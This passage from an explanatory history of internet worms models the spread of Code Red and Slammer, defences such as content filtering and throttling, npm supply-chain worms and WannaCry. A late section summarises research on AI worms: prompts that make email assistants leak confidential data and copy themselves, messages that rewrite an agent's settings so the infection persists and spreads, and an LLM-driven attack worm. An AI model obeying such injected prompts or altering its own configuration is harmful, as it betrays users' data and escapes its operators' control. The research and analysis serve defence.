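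That second outbreak also shows that the contact rate can fall for reasons other than patching. Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of 0.7 per hour to the 1 August outbreak. Since $\beta$ is proportional to $N$, they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines was a little under 40% of its July level. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July count. Part of the difference may be because some internet providers had temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which reduces successful contacts without fixing any machine.

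### One packet and no waiting

SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, appeared in January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database program through a component that accepts queries from other machines. Code Red, an earlier worm, had to connect to each target before it could send its 4 kilobytes of code. An infected machine sent a short request and waited for a reply, but most random addresses never replied. Code Red ran about 100 of these attempts at once but managed only 11 probes per second, so each attempt took about nine seconds on average. Because waiting for replies limited its speed, a faster internet link would hardly have helped.

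Slammer was only 376 bytes long. With addressing information added, it fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which was enough to take over a vulnerable machine. It used UDP, which sends packets without first opening a connection, so an infected machine didn't have to wait for replies or check whether there was a machine at the address. It could send copies as fast as its link could carry them.

A 100-megabit-per-second link can carry about 31,000 of these packets per second. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2003) reports a maximum of 26,000 packets per second from one machine and an average of about 4,000 per infected machine early in the outbreak. That average is about 13 megabits per second. *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) cites reports of single servers sending over 50 megabits per second.

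For Slammer, with 4,000 probes per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, $\beta$ is about 0.07 per second, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. Slammer had about a fifth as many machines to find as Code Red but probed more than 360 times as fast.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Probes per second from each infected machine | 11 | 4,000 |
| Machines infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
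| Contact rate from the formula | 3.3 per hour | 4.2 per minute |
| Contact rate fitted to the observed growth | 1.6 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Doubling time from the formula | 13 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Doubling time from the fitted rate | 26 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

For Slammer, the formula gives a lower rate than the fit, whereas for Code Red it gives a higher one. One likely reason is that 75,000 is a minimum estimate of the number of vulnerable machines. With 125,000, the formula would match the fit.

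A worm that needs connections could also send its opening requests at full speed and handle any replies separately. Moore and colleagues note that this takes more work to program, but they warn against treating Slammer's speed as a freak result of UDP or of one unusually convenient flaw.

### The published doubling times

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the first analysis of the outbreak, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gave the often-repeated figures of 8.5 seconds and 37 minutes. These appear to be $1/\beta$, the average time one machine takes to infect another, rather than the doubling times that the model gives for the fitted rates. At 7 victims per minute, an infected machine finds a new victim every 8.6 seconds, and at 1.6 per hour, it finds one every 37.5 minutes.

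In a time of $1/\beta$, the infected population grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. It more than doubles because each infected machine finds one victim in that time, and each new victim starts probing immediately and finds victims of its own before the period is over. The population doubles in $\ln 2/\beta$, which is about 6 seconds for Slammer and 26 minutes for Code Red.

The later magazine article omits the 8.5-second figure but keeps the 37 minutes for Code Red. The printed version, headed *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), includes a chart of Slammer's growth with a fitted rate of 6.7 per minute, or a doubling time of 6.2 seconds.

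For Code Red, 26 minutes is the better estimate of the doubling time. For Slammer, 8.5 seconds is still a reasonable working estimate because it lies between the 6 seconds from the fitted rate and the 10 seconds from the probe count. Growing from one infected machine to half of 75,000 takes about 15 doublings, or just over two minutes at that pace. The model adds one more doubling because growth has already slowed by then. With that extra doubling, the time ranges from about a minute and a half, if the worm doubles every 6 seconds, to two and three-quarter minutes, if it doubles every 10.

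### 25 January 2003

Slammer began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January, which was half past midnight on the US East Coast. The fitted curve reaches its midpoint nine seconds after 05:30. Tracing the curve back to one infected machine gives a start time of about 05:28:30, though chance early in the spread could shift that by some seconds either way. Nobody has found the first infected machine.

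Within three minutes, infected machines were sending over 55 million probes per second, or roughly 180 gigabits per second. The rate then abruptly stopped rising, while the model's curve would have kept climbing. If 75,000 machines had each sent 4,000 probes per second, the total would have been 300 million, but the actual peak averaged only about 730 per machine. Infected machines at the same site had to share one outgoing link, so each additional infection there added little or nothing to the worm's total output. Some networks also failed under the load.

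The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to Moore and colleagues. Ten minutes is better read as an upper limit than as a measured time, since they couldn't tell exactly when each machine was infected. At 55 million random probes per second, 90% of all addresses should receive at least one probe within three minutes. The first analysis more cautiously estimates a little over ten minutes for this, but doesn't show the calculation. Either way, most of the vulnerable machines were infected before anyone could have identified the worm.

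Many sites reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour had set their routers and firewalls to discard UDP packets addressed to port 1434, which Slammer used. The filters relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because even the earliest came long after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could.

eWeek reported that traffic was much lower by Saturday evening, though many systems stayed down into Monday. In *FrankenPatch*, Berinato (2003) credits internet providers, who agreed to block port 1434, with preventing a second wave when offices opened on Monday. When they unblocked the port ten days later, infections rose again. In mid-July, one monitoring service still saw Slammer twice as often as any other worm.

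### How researchers counted the victims

Moore and colleagues monitored blocks of mostly unused internet addresses. These should receive little traffic, so almost any packet that arrives is suspicious. Their monitors covered about one address in 16,000. Because the worm picked addresses at random, they could estimate the total number of probes across the internet by multiplying the number they received by about 16,000. Their best record of the first minutes came from the University of Wisconsin, but it stopped temporarily after about 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

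Slammer's author, like Code Red's, made mistakes in the random-number generator. One was adding a number where the author probably meant to subtract it. Another was failing to clear old data from a processor register. As a result, each copy of the worm could reach only some of the internet's addresses, however long it ran. These mistakes hindered Slammer much less than the fixed seed had hindered Code Red, because each copy took its seed from the number of milliseconds since its machine had started. Different copies therefore covered different addresses, and together they reached all of them.

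The mistakes did make victims harder to count, because many copies never probed any of the monitored addresses. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treated this as a minimum. eWeek reported more than 200,000 infected machines, while *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, given on behalf of the CERT Coordination Center, put the number at 55,000 after 24 hours. Pethia's figure for Code Red, 265,000, is also lower than Moore and colleagues' count, by about 26%. Since the gap is almost the same for both worms, the most likely explanation is that CERT's sources saw a smaller part of the internet.

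### Why machines were open after six months

Microsoft released a patch on 24 July 2002, 185 days before the outbreak. Much of the worm's code came from an exploit published in the meantime.

The patch was hard to install. Administrators had to run scripts, move files by hand, and change permissions and settings in the Windows registry. Many put it off for fear of breaking a database that their organisation depended on, and Berinato reports that some financial institutions required six weeks of testing before any patch went live. Others waited for a service pack, a large bundle of fixes that Microsoft had tested together. Service Pack 3, which included this fix, came out on 17 January 2003, only eight days before the worm, and at least one accounting product wouldn't run with that service pack.

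Some administrators installed the patch and then unknowingly undid it. On 30 October 2002, Microsoft released a separate fix for a memory leak in SQL Server. This fix included an old copy of the file that contained the security flaw, so installing it on a patched server could make the server vulnerable again. Microsoft told customers in its security bulletin to install the memory fix first. Anyone who installed the security patch first had to answer "no" if the installer asked whether to overwrite files. After the outbreak, Microsoft reissued one of its later security patches with the memory fix built in, according to its support article *A denial of service security issue about the W32.Slammer worm*.

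Many other owners didn't know they had the software. Microsoft also made a small version of the database, called MSDE, which other companies could build into their own products. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows flaws, found it in about 130 products and guessed that half of all corporate desktop computers had a copy. It ran in the background, where most administrators didn't see it. Beth Israel Deaconess Hospital in Boston had patched its main database servers but still had an outbreak because of MSDE. The worm also infected machines at Microsoft.

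If every owner had installed the patch properly, there would have been no outbreak, because the worm could not infect a machine with the corrected file in place. Berinato therefore goes too far in concluding that Slammer was "unstoppable" and denying that universal patching would have prevented it. But Berinato has good evidence that owners were not simply careless, and under the growth model, a partial improvement in patching would have slowed the worm only a little. The table, which assumes 4,000 probes per second, shows what would have happened if the owners of some of the 75,000 machines had patched in time.

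| Share of the 75,000 patched beforehand | Doubling time | Time from one infected machine to half of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| 50% | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 90% | 99 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 17 minutes | 2.6 hours |

To slow Slammer to Code Red's pace, owners would have had to patch all but about 480 of the machines. Patching fewer would still have helped, because the worm couldn't have infected the patched machines or used them to send traffic. But owners who hadn't patched would have had only minutes more to respond.

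### Cash machines, flights and emergency lines

Slammer had no instructions to delete, copy or change anything. Most of the damage came from the traffic. A single infected server could send more packets than its site's internet link could carry, which cut off every other computer at the site, including the patched ones. Routers and switches also crashed, including several in Berkeley's computer science department, probably because handling so many packets to so many new addresses used up their memory or processing power.

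Enterprise Systems Journal's *Killing Slammer Is Not Enough* (2003) cites Keynote Systems measurements showing that websites slowed by an average of 50% in the United States and 30% in the Asia-Pacific region. Moore and colleagues found that most of the large providers that carry traffic between networks stayed stable, although the journal says the worm overwhelmed the entire internet. The worst congestion was on the links between individual sites and their providers.

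Part of Bank of America's cash machine network stopped working. In Vancouver, large numbers of cash machines and shop payment terminals were out for a couple of hours, according to a source quoted by eWeek. Airlines cancelled flights. Covenant Health's six-hospital network went down, and its doctors went back to paper records.

Accounts of the effect on emergency calls differ. Dacey, a GAO official, testified to Congress that the worm reportedly shut down an emergency call centre (*Information Security*, 2003). Moore and colleagues describe a narrower failure, of the data-entry terminals at the 911 centre in Bellevue, Washington. Without the terminals, staff take longer to record calls and pass them on, but callers may still be able to get through.

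### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

Slammer also got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The operating company's firewall was blocking port 1434, which should have kept the worm out, but a consultant had a line into the company's network that bypassed the firewall. A server at the consultant's firm had caught the worm. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission information notice (NRC, 2003), the worm came in over that line and spread from the corporate network to the plant's.

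The plant's computers slowed down during the morning. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost a display that shows the condition of the reactor, and it stayed off for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Operators use both systems to monitor temperature and pressure during accidents, CBS News reported, but the NRC doesn't formally class them as safety equipment. The plant's control and protection systems kept working. The reactor had already been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over its vessel.

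The NRC did not consider the event significant, which seems fair because the reactor was already off. At a running plant, the operators would have had to manage without the display for most of an evening. According to the notice, the two main causes were the line behind the firewall and the fact that the plant's computer engineers did not know the patch existed. In February 2002 the NRC had ordered plants to deal with outside connections that bypassed their defences. The company's IT staff handled the order but didn't tell the plant's engineers what they had done.

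In this case, people had hours to act. The display failed about sixteen hours after the worm appeared, long after other organisations had begun filtering its traffic and on the same day that Microsoft and CERT issued public warnings. Someone who knew about the consultant's line could have disconnected it that morning.

### What a different payload could have done

Because Slammer existed only in memory, shutting down an infected machine removed it. The staff at Davis-Besse disconnected their server, installed the patch and reconnected it. If Slammer had damaged disks, as Witty did fourteen months later, it would have damaged tens of thousands of databases, some without recent backups. Moore and colleagues expected that a destructive version would have had far more severe effects.

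Slammer was also unusually easy to filter because its packets all looked alike and hardly anyone needed port 1434 open to the internet. If a worm had used the same port as ordinary websites, operators would have had to either let it through or block their own visitors. Moore and colleagues thought that blocking could have done more harm than the worm.

Slammer's traffic caused the damage, but it also revealed the worm. Researchers estimate that if Slammer had stopped probing after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. The worm's author could later have used more than 75,000 servers for another purpose.

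Slammer's speed also put less popular software at risk. Before 2003, a program that ran on 20,000 machines seemed a poor target for a worm, because random probes would rarely find those machines. In the model, a worm would need more than two days to spread from one machine to half of the 20,000 at Code Red's 11 probes per second, but only about nine minutes at Slammer's 4,000. The Witty worm, which infected only 12,000 machines, confirmed the risk to less popular software in 2004.

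## How fast a defence must act to contain a worm

Many sites were filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues calculated how quickly such filters would have to start working. They simulated outbreaks under several defences and looked for the longest reaction time that would still contain each outbreak.

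The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, and each infected machine sent 10 probes per second to random addresses. Moore and colleagues counted a defence as completely effective if, in 95% of runs, the worm had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They thought even highly motivated specialists would need at least that long to start removing a worm from infected machines. They used the 95% standard because a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

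### Blocking addresses and filtering content

The study compared address blocking with content filtering. In address blocking, defenders keep a list of infected machines, and everyone discards packets from those addresses. This works with ordinary equipment and doesn't require anyone to understand the worm, but defenders must detect and list every newly infected machine. In content filtering, everyone discards packets that contain a signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies the worm. A signature is harder to produce, but one is enough to stop every copy. If a worm changed its bytes each time it copied itself, every copy would need its own signature, and filtering would work no better than address blocking.

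Moore and colleagues first assumed ideal conditions, in which every uninfected machine took part and received each update at the same moment. Under these conditions, address blocking contained the worm only if the uninfected machines began ignoring each infected one within 20 minutes of its infection. Content filtering worked if it started within 2 hours of the first infection.

The 20-minute limit follows from the contact rate $\beta$. At 10 probes per second, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find a victim. If everyone ignores it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the reaction time $\tau$ is longer, the share of vulnerable machines that the worm eventually infects, $z$, is the solution of

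$$z = 1 - e^{-\beta \tau z}$$

With a reaction time of 30 minutes, the worm infects nearly 60% of vulnerable machines, and with an hour it infects 94%. Moore and colleagues write that any reaction time over 20 minutes would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine, but in their model the outbreak ends before it reaches them all. An increase from 20 minutes to 30 therefore turns complete success into failure. Content filtering has no such threshold. The worm spreads freely until filtering starts and then stops spreading, so each minute of delay adds the machines infected in that minute.

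Faster worms leave less time:

| Probes per second from each infected machine | Infection held to | Limit for address blocking | Limit for content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10% | about 12 seconds | 2 minutes |

The 12-second limit is calculated from the contact rate, and the other limits come from Moore and colleagues. Their 3-minute limit is probably generous, since the same calculation gives about 2 minutes. In one passage they also give 18 minutes as the limit for 1% infection, but under the growth model that time corresponds to 10%.

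### Two minutes for Slammer

A worm's contact rate depends only on its probe rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines, so Slammer's 4,000 probes per second among 75,000 machines are equivalent to about 833 per second among the simulation's 360,000. Scaling the 18-minute limit to that rate leaves about 2.2 minutes for content filtering.

Even this is slightly too long, because a smaller population takes fewer doublings to reach 10%. In the growth model, an outbreak that starts from one machine reaches a share $i$ of $N$ vulnerable machines after an average time of

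$$t = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{N i}{1-i}$$

By this calculation, Slammer would reach 10% infection in 129 seconds, or in 77 seconds at the faster contact rate fitted to its observed growth, 7 victims per minute for each infected machine. Address blocking would have been hopeless because everyone would have had to start ignoring each infected machine within 9 to 14 seconds.

Detecting Slammer in time might have been feasible. The researchers' monitors covered about one address in 16,000, so a single infected machine would have sent them a packet every four seconds on average. As the worm multiplied, they would have received their first ten packets within about 20 seconds. Defenders would then have had one to two minutes to recognise the packets as a worm, write a signature, send it to every network and switch on the filters. A person could hardly have read an alert and persuaded a manager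 to block a port in that time.

### Filters at the 100 largest providers

No real defence covers every machine, so Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage. They used a map of how 11,582 networks, each run by a single organisation, were connected on the day of the Code Red outbreak. They placed 338,652 of the infected machines in their home networks and worked out the shortest route between each pair. The filters ran either at the borders of randomly chosen customer networks or inside the best-connected internet providers, which also carry traffic between other networks.

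| Where the filters run | Network-to-network paths covered | Machine-to-machine paths covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of customer networks | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| 75% of customer networks | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| 10 largest providers | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| 40 largest providers | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| 100 largest providers | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Everywhere | 100.0% | 99.3% |

With a 2-hour reaction time and filters at 75% of customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines in a day. With filters at the 40 largest providers instead, it infected less than 5%. A few dozen companies could therefore contain the worm better than thousands of their customers could, but they would all have had to install the same system and trust it to block traffic automatically.

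Even filters at the 100 largest providers couldn't keep infection below 18% against a worm sending 100 probes per second. Even a reaction time under a second didn't help, because the worm kept spreading along paths that had no filter.

The 1.1% of machine-to-machine paths left unfiltered must be concentrated, most likely inside large networks, to let so much through. If they were spread evenly, the contact rate would fall from 28 victims per hour to about 0.3, and a worm starting from one machine would infect roughly 1,800 in a day, or 0.5% of the total. Traffic between two machines in the same network doesn't cross a border where a provider could filter it, which would explain why 0.7% of paths stay open even with filters everywhere. In a network with 5% of the vulnerable machines, a worm sending 100 probes per second would double its infections every half hour and reach nearly all of those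 machines within a day.

By the same reasoning, Slammer would have infected more than 18% of its targets even if the 100 largest providers had blocked it instantly, assuming its victims were spread across networks much as Code Red's were. To protect those targets, organisations would also have needed filters inside their own networks.

### Faster worms, predicted in 2002

Five months before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues warned that people would soon be too slow to stop worms. In their simulation, a worm that probed ten times as fast as Code Red infected its victims in under an hour. A version with better ways of choosing targets took about 15 minutes. They called this faster version a "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark about 15 minutes of fame. They also argued that an attacker who prepared thoroughly could infect almost all the vulnerable servers on the internet in less than thirty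 seconds.

Slammer showed that a worm could spread faster than people could respond, even without the more sophisticated methods. The thirty-second worm remains a calculation. Its early copies would have had to work almost perfectly, and Staniford and colleagues acknowledged that copies might interfere with one another in ways that are hard to analyse, for instance by congesting the network.

A worm could also spread slowly, travelling only along connections people make anyway, such as visits to websites or file-sharing. It would not produce the burst of probes that monitors detect. An estimate based on one university's traffic suggested that such a worm in a popular file-sharing program could reach about 9 million machines within a month. Defenders would have weeks to respond, but might not notice the worm in that time.

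In 2002 specialists identified new worms mainly by discussing them on a few email lists, which took hours at best. Staniford and colleagues proposed a cyber equivalent of the US Centers for Disease Control, with sensors across the internet, experts on call to analyse worms, and software in the network that could block them. They did not settle who would control the blocking software or who would pay if it blocked the wrong traffic.

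### Automatic defences and false alarms

An automatic defence can also slow a worm to give people time to respond. One such defence, throttling, limits how many new addresses each machine can contact per second. Ordinary users rarely notice, because they mostly return to the same few sites and servers. Moore and colleagues estimated that throttling could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine used it, though the worm would still spread exponentially.

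Limiting how often a machine can contact new addresses can help much more against a worm that probes very fast. If every machine had been limited to one new address per second, Slammer's doubling time would have risen from 10 seconds to 11 hours. But if only half the vulnerable machines had the limit, the other half would have kept the worm doubling about every 20 seconds. A worm might also switch off a limit that runs on the machine it controls, so it is safer to enforce the limit in the network equipment.

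Another defence, LaBrea, answered probes to unused addresses and kept the connection open, so that a worm like Code Red wasted time on machines that didn't exist. It would have done nothing against Slammer, which didn't wait for answers. During the Code Red outbreak, some sites used Cisco equipment to inspect web requests and discard only the worm's. This let them keep their public websites open, but people had to write and install the signature that identified the worm's requests.

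In the years after Slammer, researchers built systems to write signatures automatically. Most looked for a string of bytes that suddenly appeared in traffic from many senders to many recipients. Worms produce this pattern, but so do popular downloads, mass mailings and new versions of ordinary programs. An attacker could also send fake worm traffic containing a common phrase, so that the system would block legitimate traffic that used it.

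False alarms are a serious problem for a system that has to act everywhere within two minutes. Suppose 10,000 networks each have a detector that raises a false alarm once in a million minutes, or about once every two years. Together they produce 14 false alarms a day. If the system waits until two networks raise the alarm in the same minute, the rate drops to about one every two weeks, and with three networks it drops to one in 11 years. But these figures assume that the false alarms are independent, and a new version of a popular program could set off thousands of detectors at once. Waiting for each extra confirmation also gives a real worm more time to spread.

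Filtering by content can also do more harm than blocking addresses when it goes wrong. Wrongly blocking an address cuts off one machine, or everyone who shares that address, while wrongly filtering a pattern can stop a service for the whole internet. Moore and colleagues thought well-chosen signatures would rarely do this, but a system that writes a signature in seconds has little time to test it.

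### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

Some people wanted to use worms to repair the machines that other worms had infected. An infected machine reveals its address with every probe it sends, so anyone who knows the flaw could use it to get in and repair the machine. A few people built such countermeasures against Code Red II, a separate worm of August 2001 that left a back door on the machines it infected. Staniford and colleagues called the idea superficially appealing, but pointed out that a worm could keep the repairers out by fixing the flaw once it was in.

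In August 2003, somebody released a repair worm called Welchia. It used the same Windows flaw as Blaster, a worm that had appeared a week earlier. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July. Welchia removed Blaster, tried to download and install the patch, and restarted the machine. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Before attacking an address, Welchia sent a short message to check whether a machine was there, and these messages overloaded many networks. The worm caused serious disruption, including at Air Canada's check-in desks and on the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also installed an untested change on working machines without permission and restarted them at arbitrary moments, which careful operators avoid doing. Even with a harmless payload, Welchia would have had to spread faster than Blaster to protect many machines, and the traffic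 from spreading that fast would have been a problem.

### Why there has been no second Slammer

No later worm has infected so many machines across the internet in ten minutes, partly because random probes now reach far fewer vulnerable programs. In August 2004, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, so most unexpected packets never reached the programs behind it. Home routers also let several machines share one public address. The router usually discards a packet that none of those machines asked for, because it has nowhere to send it.

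In the growth model, these measures have the same effect as patching because they reduce the number of machines a worm can reach. Operating systems also became harder to exploit reliably because they now place programs at unpredictable locations in memory and block code from running in areas meant for data. An exploit that relies on a guessed address often crashes its target instead of infecting it.

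Attackers' motives also shifted towards profit. Slammer brought its author no obvious gain. Criminals who steal passwords or send spam need victims' machines to keep working and their owners not to notice. A worm that congests the internet is noticed at once and prompts people to patch the flaw it uses.

Default firewalls and shared addresses did not make large worms impossible. Conficker appeared in November 2008, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier, and infected millions of machines. But it took weeks to reach that size. Later versions also spread by guessing passwords on office networks and copying themselves to USB drives, which let them get past a firewall at the edge of a network. Conficker fits the view that blocking unexpected traffic prevents ten-minute outbreaks but leaves the inside of an organisation exposed, much as in Moore and colleagues'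 simulation.

Conficker is less clear evidence about motives. Its creators built it to fetch instructions from a changing list of internet domain names, presumably to make money from the infected machines, yet they made little use of it. The attention it drew may have put them off. In February 2009, about three months after the worm appeared, a group of companies and researchers announced that they were jointly registering or blocking those names before the worm's creators could use them. The first versions generated 250 names a day and a later one 50,000, so the group needed help from domain registries in many countries. Blocking the names made the infected machines harder to control but didn't remove the worm, and many machines stayed infected for years.

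Flaws that worms could reach over the network still existed in 2017, when WannaCry (covered in the next section) spread directly between Windows machines. Fewer machines were reachable, which probably explains most of the difference in speed. Attackers' motives may explain why nobody has tried harder, but they are weak protection, because an attacker who wants disruption for its own sake, such as a government at war, has no reason to avoid notice.

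### Worms in a package registry

The worms of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoided firewalls by spreading through software that people chose to download. Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it adds itself to the packages that the token can update and releases new versions of them. Microsoft considers this automatic spreading the most significant capability of ChainDrop, a 2026 descendant of Shai-Hulud.

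Defenders have no single flaw to patch when a worm spreads through npm, because it logs in with valid credentials and publishes packages in the normal way. But unlike Slammer, the worm depends on a service with one operator, GitHub, which can remove an infected package for everyone at once.

GitHub learned of the Shai-Hulud worm on 14 September 2025, according to its post *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). It removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that carried known traces of the worm. GitHub calls the removal immediate but doesn't say how many hours it took. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), a US government alert, followed on 23 September, nine days after GitHub learned of the attack.

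Later waves were faster. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, recorded 84 infected releases within six minutes on 11 May 2026, and 373 by the end of the day. The next evening, somebody published the worm's source code, making it available to copycats. On 19 May, another wave produced 639 infected releases of 323 packages in about an hour.

GitHub added several defences between May and July 2026. Package owners could require a person to approve each release before it went public. When the email address on an important account changed, GitHub made the account read-only for 72 hours, which gave its owner time to notice a takeover. GitHub also announced that the next version of npm's software would no longer run a package's installation scripts by default, because worms used these scripts to start running. Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, began waiting three days before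 suggesting a new release, though it still proposed security fixes at once.

These measures did not prevent the ChainDrop outbreak on 4 August 2026. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reconstructed its course, with times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:35 | First infected release, of a popular package called keyv |
| 09:38 | The worm starts publishing itself in other people's packages |
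| 10:17 | First public warning |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing infected releases |
| about 11:15 | npm restores the previous version of keyv |
| 13:20 | 444 packages and 2,212 infected releases identified so far |
| 18:10 | Two packages still offer an infected release as their latest version |

GitHub had complete control over the registry and acted within about 20 minutes of the public warning, but the first removal still came 64 minutes after the first infected release. In that same minute, the worm began spreading into two groups totalling 152 packages.

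The attacker had taken over a maintainer's GitHub account and used the projects' own automated release process, so the infected releases carried valid certificates of origin. These certificates accurately recorded the code and process that produced each package, but they couldn't show whether the maintainer had approved the code.

The number of machines ChainDrop infected is hard to estimate. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the affected packages' usual traffic, which includes automated systems downloading the same package repeatedly. The keyv package is normally downloaded about 15,000 times a minute, so its infected version could have been downloaded at most about 1.5 million times in the 100 minutes before npm replaced it. The true number must be lower, because many projects are set to use a particular older version.

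A project that waited three days before installing ordinary new releases would have avoided nearly all of ChainDrop's malicious releases, because npm had withdrawn most of them by the evening. Delaying a security patch leaves a known flaw open, which is why GitHub exempts security fixes from the wait.

Removing a package from the registry doesn't clean a machine that has already installed it. The owner also has to replace every password and token the worm could have copied. Unit 42 found that the worm of 11 May ran a program that checked a stolen GitHub token every minute and deleted the user's files if somebody had cancelled the token, so responders had to remove the program first.

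Signatures have also failed against known versions of a worm. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the security firm Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. The payload had got past npm's malware scanning after a gap of 111 days. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) was describing such outbreaks as ordinary events and added another case, the compromise of Tensorlake.

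### Self-copying prompts and worms that use AI

ChainDrop also left files in code repositories that started the worm when a developer opened the project in certain AI coding tools, even if the developer installed no package. Researchers have also shown that AI assistants can spread a worm written in ordinary language.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) describes a test with email assistants that look up earlier messages when writing replies. The researchers emailed a prompt that made an assistant reveal confidential data and copy the prompt into its outgoing message. When another assistant later retrieved that message, it did the same. They named the worm Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. They also built a filter to detect such prompts and reported a low rate of false alarms.

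Later experiments used AI agents, which can change files and run programs as well as write text. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a single message changed an agent's settings so that the attack survived a restart and spread to every other agent it encountered. The researchers tested this with five language models in a closed environment. None of the public configurations of the agent software they examined had enabled the controls that would have stopped this cycle of infection. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extended the attack across different agent systems, using files that the agents keep and reread.

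*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, argues that no patch can remove this weakness, because the worm exploits the same ability to follow instructions that makes an agent useful. That may be true of the language model itself, but the AgentWorm results suggest that changing the surrounding software can stop the spread, for example by preventing an incoming message from altering an agent's settings.

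A provider that runs an assistant on its own servers can add a filter for all its users at once, as GitHub can with npm. These experiments don't show how long a provider would take to notice an outbreak and respond. When people run agent software on their own machines, each of them has to change the settings, so the fix spreads as slowly as any other patch.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that attacks ordinary computers, using a language model to plan a separate attack on each one. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, copy and run it, and the worm runs it on infected machines that have suitable graphics processors. No provider could intervene, because there is no account to suspend or central server to switch off.

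Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times in a sealed network of 33 machines, all with common vulnerabilities or weak settings. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%. It also exploited three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended, by reading public descriptions of them during the attack. Patching one flaw closed only one of its routes, and a signature for one attack might not match the next.

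The conditions favoured the worm, since the researchers had planted the weaknesses and nobody was defending the network, but they also deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week. At a steady pace, that means doubling every day and a half, thousands of times slower than Slammer. Defenders who noticed such a worm on its first day would have time to disconnect machines by hand. Most organisations would need longer than that to patch the flaws, and Guan and colleagues expect that a worm able to use new disclosures within days could outpace patching.

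## WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks that used a flaw already patched

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts people's files and demands payment to restore them. It began spreading between Windows computers on Friday 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. People had hours to respond, compared with minutes for Slammer.

The flaw was in an old version of the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. An attacker could run code on a machine by sending the right messages to its port 445, without the user clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept the flaw secret for more than five years before telling Microsoft in February 2017, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). Microsoft released the patch on 14 March. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen hacking tools,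 including EternalBlue, an exploit for this flaw. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it wrote EternalBlue (Wu, *EternalBlue explained*, 2026), but Microsoft says the exploit came from the agency.

Attackers were using the leaked tools well before the worm appeared. *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, initially found about 100,000 machines carrying DoublePulsar, a back door from the same leak. WannaCry was an n-day attack, meaning that it used a flaw that had already been patched, and the exploit had been public for about four weeks. Rob Shaw, deputy chief executive of NHS Digital, which at the time ran national computer systems for England's health service, later told members of Parliament that it was a "zero-day attack" on a flaw nobody had exploited (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

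### One unregistered web address

Each infected machine tried to connect to port 445 on random internet addresses and on the other machines in its network. When it found an unpatched machine, it used EternalBlue to get in and DoublePulsar to load the ransomware. Office computers often accept file-sharing connections from one another, so one infection could spread through a whole organisation.

Before encrypting anything, each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact a web domain with a long, meaningless name, and shut itself down if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the domain, so at first every copy kept running.

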